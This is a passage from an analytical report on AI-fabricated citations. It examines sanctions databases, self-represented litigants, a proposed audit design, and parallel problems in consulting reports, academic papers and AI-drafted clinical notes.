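The fourth-quarter figure is even less complete. The database had 117 cases by late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter, barely half the previous quarter's total. Such a sudden drop probably reflects decisions that Charlotin has not found yet. The evidence supports a plateau in 2026 after very fast growth in 2025, but it is too early to say that cases are falling.

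Charlotin attributes the decrease largely to better AI models and tools. According to Henderson, he also credits greater awareness of hallucinations. The first explanation may be right, although Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than some older models. Neither is specific to sanctions or court rules, and the quarterly counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

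### Which lawyers get caught

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025) used the database to study the lawyers involved. Pfefferkorn downloaded the American cases and removed those of self-represented litigants and expert witnesses, which left 114 decisions from June 2023 to October 2025. Pfefferkorn then read the court orders, looked up missing details in the case records and estimated each firm's size from its website or legal directories. Because some cases involved more than one firm, the study covered 129 firms and government offices.

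| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

About 90 percent were thus solo practices or small firms. The large firms included K&L Gates from *Lacey* and Butler Snow from *Johnson*.

Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up most of the list even if every lawyer were equally careful. Showing that small firms are more likely to make errors would require knowing what share of court documents they file. They do have fewer people to check a draft, and Pfefferkorn points to their heavy workloads and lack of support staff.

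The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent. The rest fit neither category, including some bankruptcy and family cases. Firm size may partly explain this split, because people who sue over an injury or a lost job often hire small firms, while the companies they sue can afford large ones. A large defense firm is also better able to check its opponent's citations.

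Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34 and Westlaw's AI tools in six. In Vaquill's count a year later, ChatGPT again appeared in about half of the 117 entries that named a tool.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer with four in 30 days. When decisions come so close together, the lawyer may have filed all of the documents before the first ruling, so repeat cases like these don't necessarily show that sanctions fail to deter. Measuring deterrence would require checking what lawyers file after a court has caught them.

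Pfefferkorn's sample is also out of date. The database had more than five times as many entries involving American lawyers a year later.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Most of the American entries involve people without lawyers, and their number in court has grown. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, around 11 percent of cases involved someone representing themselves, but this rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was mostly in simpler cases, such as consumer credit disputes, and hardly appeared in complex ones, such as patent lawsuits.

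These cases also produced more work for courts. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries (motions, responses, orders and other recorded events) in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more docket entries per court than before ChatGPT.

Shah and Levy used a program that detects AI-generated text to check a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. The program flagged 1 percent of the complaints from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

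*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found similar results in about 2.8 million cases. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent afterward. These plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 lawsuits a quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, while the number filed by lawyers fell slightly.

Cohen-Sasson then looked at 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, mostly to see how their writing had changed. The study measured three features common in AI-generated text: sentences of similar length, certain characteristic words and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the share that scored high on these features rose by 13.9 percentage points.

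The flagged complaints looked more professional but did no better in court. They had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 in other complaints from the same period. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, too small a sample to tell whether AI affected the chance of winning. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it is "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win.

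People with weak claims may be more likely to rely on a chatbot when no lawyer will take their case, so the higher dismissal rate does not prove that AI harmed these cases. Neither study reports how many of the citations were false, but more lawsuits, with more citations in each, create more opportunities for error.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI caused the increase in lawsuits. It notes that filings by self-represented litigants began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and attributes the increase to growing household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights laws. The paper also notes that the share of self-represented litigants rose from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, before generative AI could have been the cause.

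These are plausible causes, and both studies acknowledge that they cannot prove AI was responsible. But in Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterward.

Georgetown Law also objects that AI detectors are unreliable and that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cited for their detector did not use legal text. The second point is less convincing, because the detector wrongly flagged only one of the 800 pre-ChatGPT complaints in their sample. The detector could still miss AI text that someone had rewritten, in which case the true share would be higher than 18 percent.

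### Why the counts cannot show whether sanctions work

The number of cases in the database depends on several things that change at the same time:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a false citation × share that courts notice and report

Sanctions and verification rules are mainly meant to reduce the third factor. The example below uses invented numbers to show what can happen when the other factors change too.

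| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Written with AI | 10% | 20% |
| Of those, containing a false citation | 5% | 3% |
| Filings with a false citation | 500 | 660 |
| Noticed and reported | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 198 |

In this example, the number of recorded cases almost doubles even though people who use AI become much more careful. If judges instead grew tired of the subject and wrote about only 10 percent of the faulty filings in the second year, the database would record 66 cases. The problem would appear to have shrunk, although the number of faulty filings had risen by almost a third.

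A new rule can itself change how many cases courts report. A certification requirement makes false citations easier to punish, so a court that adopts one may issue more decisions about false citations even if it receives fewer filings that contain them. A judge who strikes a document without explaining why may add nothing to the count.

Decisions also come months after the filings they concern. Judge Castel imposed the sanctions in *Mata* 113 days after the brief, and the Fifth Circuit took about five months in *Fletcher*. A fall in decisions in late 2026 may therefore reflect filings from the spring, before Florida's new rule took effect.

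Nobody knows how many filings somebody could have checked for false citations, and that is the most important missing number. The Canadian Federal Court, by contrast, could see that few people were following its disclosure rule because it could compare three or four declarations with almost 28,000 filings.

Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 37,765 new federal civil cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release. The database has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, and about 215 of them came from American federal courts if that quarter had the same mix of countries and courts as the rest of the database. This gives a crude ratio of one recorded decision for roughly every 175 new federal civil cases.

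This is not an error rate. The database includes criminal and prisoner cases that Cohen-Sasson excluded, and one lawsuit can produce dozens of documents. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is reasonable as a statement about caught errors, but the number of uncaught errors could be small or many times the number caught.

No published study appears to compare false citations in courts with and without a particular rule. Such a comparison would have to account for regional differences in AI use. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 33.3 percent of the relevant complaints from the Tenth Circuit's region had a high AI score, compared with 14.9 percent in the Ninth Circuit's. If the Tenth Circuit had more false citations than the Ninth after adopting its certificate rule, the rule might still have reduced them.

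### An audit that could settle it

Checking random filings, including ones that nobody suspects, would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take one sample from before a court adopted a rule and another from afterward, look up every citation, and record the share of filings that cite at least one nonexistent case. They would repeat this for the same months in a similar court without such a rule.

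The second court is necessary because models may improve everywhere at once. Suppose the share of faulty filings falls from 2 to 1 percent in the court with the rule, and from 2 to 1.6 percent in the court without it. Of the first court's 1-point drop, 0.4 points would probably have happened anyway, so the best estimate of the rule's effect is 0.6 percentage points.

False citations are rare enough that the samples have to be large. To detect a change from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂, each group needs about this many filings:

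n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change when there was none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. For a fall from 2 to 1 percent, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,313

So the audit needs about 2,300 filings in each group, or 4,600 in total, to compare one court before and after a rule. Adding a second court requires more than doubling that, because chance can affect all four samples. If the rate in the second court stays the same, the number needed in each of the four groups is:

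| Fall in faulty filings | One court, before and after | Two courts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | 430 | 1,000 |
| From 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 5,400 |
| From 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 54,800 |

For the middle row, the two-court audit would require about 21,500 filings. Researchers should also take no more than one document from each lawyer or self-represented litigant. A person who cites one fake case may well cite others, so including several documents from the same person would make the sample less informative than its size suggests.

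Most of the checking could be automated. If each filing cites ten cases, there would be 215,000 citations to look up. If CourtListener's lookup tool failed to recognize about 10 percent of them, as it did with Liu and colleagues' briefs, people would have to check about 21,500 by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,800 hours, or a year's work for one person. Checkers should not know which court or period a citation came from, so that their expectations don't affect the result. Finding misrepresented authorities would take far longer, so the researchers might do it for only part of the sample.

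Researchers can also get the documents. Shah and Levy drew a random sample of complaints from CourtListener's archive of federal court records. An audit of citations should use briefs instead, because they normally cite more cases. A court could get the briefs more easily than outside researchers, since its own filing system contains every document.

Florida's state courts would be a good place to start an audit, because the filings from before their certification rule took effect in June 2026 are still in the records. Nobody had to plan the audit in advance, and the people who wrote those filings could not have changed their behavior in anticipation of it. The Tenth Circuit's rule would allow a second audit from January 2027, but a single appeals court may take a long time to receive thousands of briefs.

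A court that has not yet adopted a rule could get a clearer answer from fewer filings by requiring the certificate in a random half of its new cases and comparing them with the other half. With only two groups, about 4,600 filings would be enough to detect a difference between 2 and 1 percent. Some lawyers would have cases in both halves and might start checking all their citations, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. The court would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the audit finds that a ruling nobody has questioned relied on a fake case.

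## Consulting, scholarship and medicine: does the model carry over?

Like lawyers, some consultants, researchers and doctors put their names to text that a language model wrote. Examples include reports sold to governments, published papers, and notes that software drafted after listening to a medical appointment. Naboulsi found that asking models for citations increased fabrication in science and medicine as well as in law, so similar errors are likely wherever people ask a chatbot for sources.

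Consulting, scholarship and medicine already hold someone responsible for the finished document, much as a court holds the signer of a brief responsible. They differ more in whether anyone can check its claims and whether anyone has a reason to.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) to review a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. The review, published on July 4, 2025, found widespread problems with the system, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

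The review also contained three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. The corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors and alerted the media (Newsday, 2025). According to Accounting Times, he had found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his own colleagues, so he was unusually well placed to notice the problem. On October 3, 91 days after publication, the department quietly posted a corrected version on its website. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to refund part of its fee.

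Some of the functions that courts perform were present here, but in a weaker form. Deloitte owed its client accurate work. An outsider who happened to read the report found the errors. Nobody had the power to question Deloitte's staff under oath about who had used AI and who had checked the result, as Wilner did with the lawyers in *Lacey*. Deloitte and the department arranged the refund between themselves. The public knows about the errors mainly because newspapers wrote about them.

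A penalty of this kind also depends on whether the client is willing to pursue it. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on suspected AI fabrications in another Deloitte report, which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had received that May. The premier's office and the health department did not immediately respond to questions, and the province had not publicly addressed the issue. It isn't clear who else would act if a consultant's client says nothing, whereas a judge who finds a fake case can punish the lawyer even if the lawyer's client has no complaint.

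Clients may have reasons not to expose fake sources. A government that has published a report and relied on its advice will share the embarrassment if the sources turn out to be fake. A company that commissioned a report to justify a decision may not want to check the footnotes carefully. Both of these reports were public, but many consulting reports are not, so a reader like Rudge never sees them.

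### How many papers cite work that does not exist?

A reference in an academic paper works much like a legal citation. It gives the authors, title, journal and year, and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that should lead to the paper. Free search engines cover most of the literature. Researchers have therefore checked whole collections of documents, including ones nobody suspected. Nobody appears to have done this for court filings.

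The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. A program searched two large databases for each cited title, then tried Google Scholar for those it could not find.

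Some real references fail such a search because of a typing error or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase since then as hallucinated. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, the humanities and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

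Other audits identified individual false references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted about 740,000 references from all 17,842 papers at six conferences on language technology. Software flagged 2,950 papers that cited titles with no close match in the databases. The researchers then checked those papers by hand and judged that only 295, one in ten, contained a false reference. The share was about 5 percent among papers with one flagged reference and 77 percent among those with four or more.

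GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found false references in at least 53, according to Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, describe how *Nature* and the company Grounded AI sampled about 4,000 publications from five big publishers, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

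| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology conferences, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology conferences, 2025 | 2.59% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS, 2025 | About 1.1% |
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | Five publishers, all subjects, 2025 | About 1.6% |
| Topaz's team | Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
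| Topaz's team | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% (1 in 458) |
| Topaz's team | Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) |

These audits give very different estimates of the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team found 4,046 in papers from the same archive over more than three years, according to ThePrint. Zhao's estimate could be too high, because it includes the effect of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Topaz's count is probably too low. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article notes that the count excluded references without a working identifier, about 23 percent of the total, and argues that many of the most blatant fakes would be among them.

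Citation-checking software can also be badly wrong. The first version of one study reported that 17 percent of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were fabricated. When the researchers went back to the papers' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14 percent, according to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

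The audits agree much more closely on the direction of change. Zhao and colleagues and Topaz's team both found that the steepest increase began in mid-2024. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examined a much smaller set of papers from a computing education conference, found three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Because these audits count all the papers they examined, closer scrutiny alone cannot explain a rise in the rate. Researchers therefore know more about how common false references are in their field than judges know about false citations in court filings.

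### Why reviewers miss them

Every NeurIPS paper has at least three reviewers, and in 2025 the conference told them to flag hallucinations, but they still missed the ones GPTZero found. Sakai and colleagues explain that false references are easy to miss because the median paper in their collection had 39 references, most affected papers contained only one or two false ones, and reviewers often have to review unfamiliar topics in a hurry.

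Reviewers also gain very little by checking references. Avianca's lawyers searched for *Varghese* because their client would benefit if the case did not exist. A reviewer gets no such benefit, and a rival research group does not lose a case if the paper is published. Academic publishing lacks the adversarial check that courts have, although *Noland* showed that this check is unreliable even in court.

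The nearest substitute is the person whose name appears in the fabricated citation. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognize the reference, which had a title resembling one of his preprints, the wrong journal and a DOI that did not lead to his work. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected the paper in March. Rudge found the errors in Deloitte's report in a similar way, through his colleagues' names.

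But this catches only some fakes. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in hallucinated references were 22.2 percent less likely to match any real researcher, and when the person is invented, there is nobody to complain. The real people whom models name tend to be prominent, with 58.3 percent more citations than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. Someone with thousands of citations may not notice a false one, and it doesn't hurt them because it can raise their citation count.

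Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job is not to check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published journal versions, and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. Journals may still keep out many problem citations by rejecting the submissions that contain them. The head of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work.

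False references then spread, as the fake cases from *Mata* did. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. Anyone who looks up such a reference will get a result and may conclude that the work exists.

### From no action to one-year bans

Until recently, a false reference rarely had any consequence. When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98 percent of the papers it had flagged. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. The lawyers in *Lacey* made the same assumption about one another.

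Some conferences have since become much stricter. During final checks for its 2026 meeting, the Association for Computational Linguistics found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted. Software flagged the references and human experts confirmed that they did not exist. ACL rejected the papers, even though some authors had probably booked their travel. It held that a false reference breaks its rules whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the organizers did not have to argue about who had used AI. The verification rules in Florida and Ontario follow the same principle.

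NeurIPS has taken both approaches. After GPTZero's report, its board said that references garbled by a language model do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. But in its 2026 competition for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS enforced a policy on the use of AI itself. Using software that detects AI-written text, it decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, and asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in another 123. A rule like this has the same weakness as the courts' disclosure rules, and enforcing it also depends on software whose results nobody can confirm by looking something up.

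The penalty that most resembles a court sanction comes from arXiv. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model produced. Under arXiv's code of conduct, "each author takes full responsibility" for the whole paper (quoted in FlowingData, 2026), much as a lawyer who signs a court filing takes responsibility for it under Rule 11.

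CERN Courier (2026) describes how arXiv's ban works. A program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. The evidence can include false references or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the year-long ban, an author may have to get some papers, typically three, through peer review before posting them. All co-authors are normally responsible, but arXiv would not suspend thousands of people in a large physics collaboration over one member's mistake.

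This rule is simpler than the law the judges had to apply in *Mata* or *Johnson* because it requires only proof that nobody checked, not proof of bad faith. It also gives each co-author a reason to ask who looked up the references, a question the two firms in *Lacey* never asked. But a statistician who ran the analysis can be penalized for a year because a colleague was careless with the bibliography.

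Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv's submission volume supports their doubt. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier (闻乐, 2026). Its moderators were struggling to keep up, according to Gault (2026), and from October 1 it limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. It still received 42,000 new papers in October (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). There might have been even more without the limit, but the moderators' workload has not gone down.

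Former editors and researchers still disagree about how journals should handle papers with false references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper that contains one. Topaz prefers a correction when the references are incidental, and told Retraction Watch that 91 percent of the flagged papers had only one or two fakes. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, distinguish papers that use references as data from those that don't. A review article, for example, summarizes earlier studies, so if some of those studies don't exist, part of its evidence is missing.

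That last distinction seems right for deciding whether to retract a paper, because journals retract papers to warn readers not to trust the findings. It is less useful for deciding whether to penalize the authors, who had not looked up the false reference and so did not know it was harmless. Judge Manasco reasoned similarly in *Johnson*, where genuine cases supported the same points but she refused to go easier on the lawyers for that reason.

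The public record is also less complete than in court. The organizers of ICLR, another AI conference, rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many there were. Topaz would not name the publishers with the highest rates, because a raw comparison would be misleading. There is usually no public record of a rejected paper, so its authors can send it elsewhere and other researchers learn nothing from it.

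### AI-written clinical notes

A clinical note records what a patient said and what the doctor found and plans to do next. Other doctors rely on it later, and insurers use it to decide what to pay for. An AI scribe records and transcribes the appointment, and a language model then drafts the note. The doctor is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it.

Suppose a patient says that her brother gets chest pain when he climbs stairs, and the note attributes the pain to her. No database can show that the sentence is false, because chest pain is a real symptom that she could easily have had. Only the people in the room know what she said, though a recording would settle the matter if the clinic had kept one. An omission is even harder to notice. If the patient mentioned an allergy and the draft left it out, the note contains no false sentence to question.

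Once the doctor has signed the note, other people consult it as evidence. A second doctor who wants to know whether the patient has had chest pain will look in the record and read that she has.

Zhao and colleagues point out that no citation index exists for factual claims in clinical notes. They expect errors in clinical documentation, and in other fields without such an index, to be more common than in science and less likely to be corrected. They are probably right about correction, but they did not examine any notes, so their expectation about frequency is a guess. It may be wrong, because an AI scribe works from a transcript of the conversation, whereas a chatbot asked for references may have only its training to go on. Scribes might be better compared with the specialist legal tools, which read real documents and still sometimes misreport them.

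To measure the error rate, somebody has to compare notes with recordings, sentence by sentence, and decide which omissions matter. Medical records are confidential, so outsiders cannot do this on the scale of the audits of academic papers.

Doctors have a fairly clear duty to check the notes they sign. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, treats a doctor's signature as confirmation that the note adequately documents the care, even if a scribe wrote it. State medical boards can take away a doctor's license, and a patient harmed by a careless note can sue, so a doctor risks at least as much as a lawyer. The doctor was also present for the visit, which makes them a better-informed checker than Peter LoDuca was when he signed the *Mata* brief. But they may be reading a fluent draft at the end of a long day, after twenty other conversations.

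Hardly anyone checks after that. American patients can generally read their notes and ask for corrections, although a clinic can refuse if it considers the record accurate. But patients usually open a note to find out what to do next. They may not understand the abbreviations, may assume that the doctor knows best, and gain nothing by proving the doctor wrong. Insurers have a motive to check, but they are looking for treatment that the note does not justify, and an invented symptom can make a bill look better supported.

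A patient won't read the note as an opponent would unless something goes badly wrong and they sue. Their lawyer will then go through every line, perhaps years after the appointment, when the recording is gone and nobody remembers the conversation.

### How the professions compare

| | Courts | Consulting | Scholarship | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an outsider can check | Citations and quotations | References and quotations, if the report is public | References | Very few |
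| Someone with a motive to check | The opponent, though not reliably | Critics of a public report | Occasionally a wrongly credited researcher | Rarely, before a lawsuit |
| Named signatory | The lawyer or litigant | Usually the firm | All the authors | The doctor |
| Body that can punish | The judge and professional regulators | Mainly the client | Journals, conferences, arXiv and employers | Medical boards, insurers and courts |
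| Public record | Published rulings | News reports and corrected versions | Corrections and retractions, but few details of rejections | Almost none |

The best argument for copying the courts is the rule that whoever signs a document answers for all of it. Like the courts' verification rules, it doesn't require anyone to define AI or prove that someone used it. It also works when the company that built the model is out of reach. ACL and arXiv could apply it without waiting for a new law, and medicine has had it for generations. Courts can also offer examples of how to apply it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents, calls the legal sector a "well-documented record" of how people handle such failures afterward.

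The argument against carrying the model over is that requiring a signature didn't expose the fake cases. LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief, and all four lawyers in the Mississippi case signed theirs. Courts discovered those errors because somebody looked up a citation, which is unusually easy to do. Without such an easy check, a signature only determines who is blamed once the damage is discovered.

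The objection is stronger, and scholarship is the best evidence for it. References are about as easy to check as legal citations, and authors put their names on their papers. But scholarship has no opposing side with a reason to check them, and thousands of false references have stayed in print. The comparison is not exact, because nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed in court. Still, it suggests that checkable claims and responsible authors are not enough to get false citations caught if nobody has a reason to look for them.

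Scholarship could fix this with the least effort, because software can check references in place of the opposing party that scholarship lacks. GPTZero's tool screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for a person to check. At five minutes each, those checks would take 750 hours for the whole conference. The organizers could also return the flagged references to the authors and ask for a link or a copy, which would take about 45 minutes for a paper with nine of them. Some of this burden would fall unfairly on researchers who cite regional journals in languages other than English, because they would have to prove more often that their sources exist. Some of the publications that *Nature* could neither clear nor confirm as faulty cited such journals.

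In consulting, the client could pay for a checker. A contract could require the firm to supply a link or copy for every source, and let the client hold back part of the fee until somebody outside the firm has checked the sources. Checking 150 sources at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours. At 200 Australian dollars an hour, that would cost 2,500 dollars, less than 1 percent of what Deloitte charged. A government could also require a public list of corrections, so that a firm cannot quietly replace a report with a new version. These measures would not show whether the firm's interviews or its analysis of the client's own data were sound, and clients are often paying for that work.

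Medicine would first have to create a record to check notes against. Clinics could keep the recordings of appointments for a few months and have someone compare a random sample of notes with them. A clinic where ten doctors each write 20 notes a day, 220 days a year, produces 44,000 notes a year. Auditing 1 percent of them at 15 minutes each would take 110 hours. The audit would miss nearly all individual errors, but it would show how common they are and which doctors sign notes without reading them. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback than the time. Stored recordings are a target for hackers and lawyers, and some patients will say less if they know the clinic is keeping the recording.

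A quicker check is for the doctor to read the main points of the draft aloud before the patient leaves. That might take a minute per patient, or 20 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. If the draft said the patient had chest pain, she could explain that it was her brother who had it. But she could not tell whether the doctor had really heard a heart murmur that the draft recorded.
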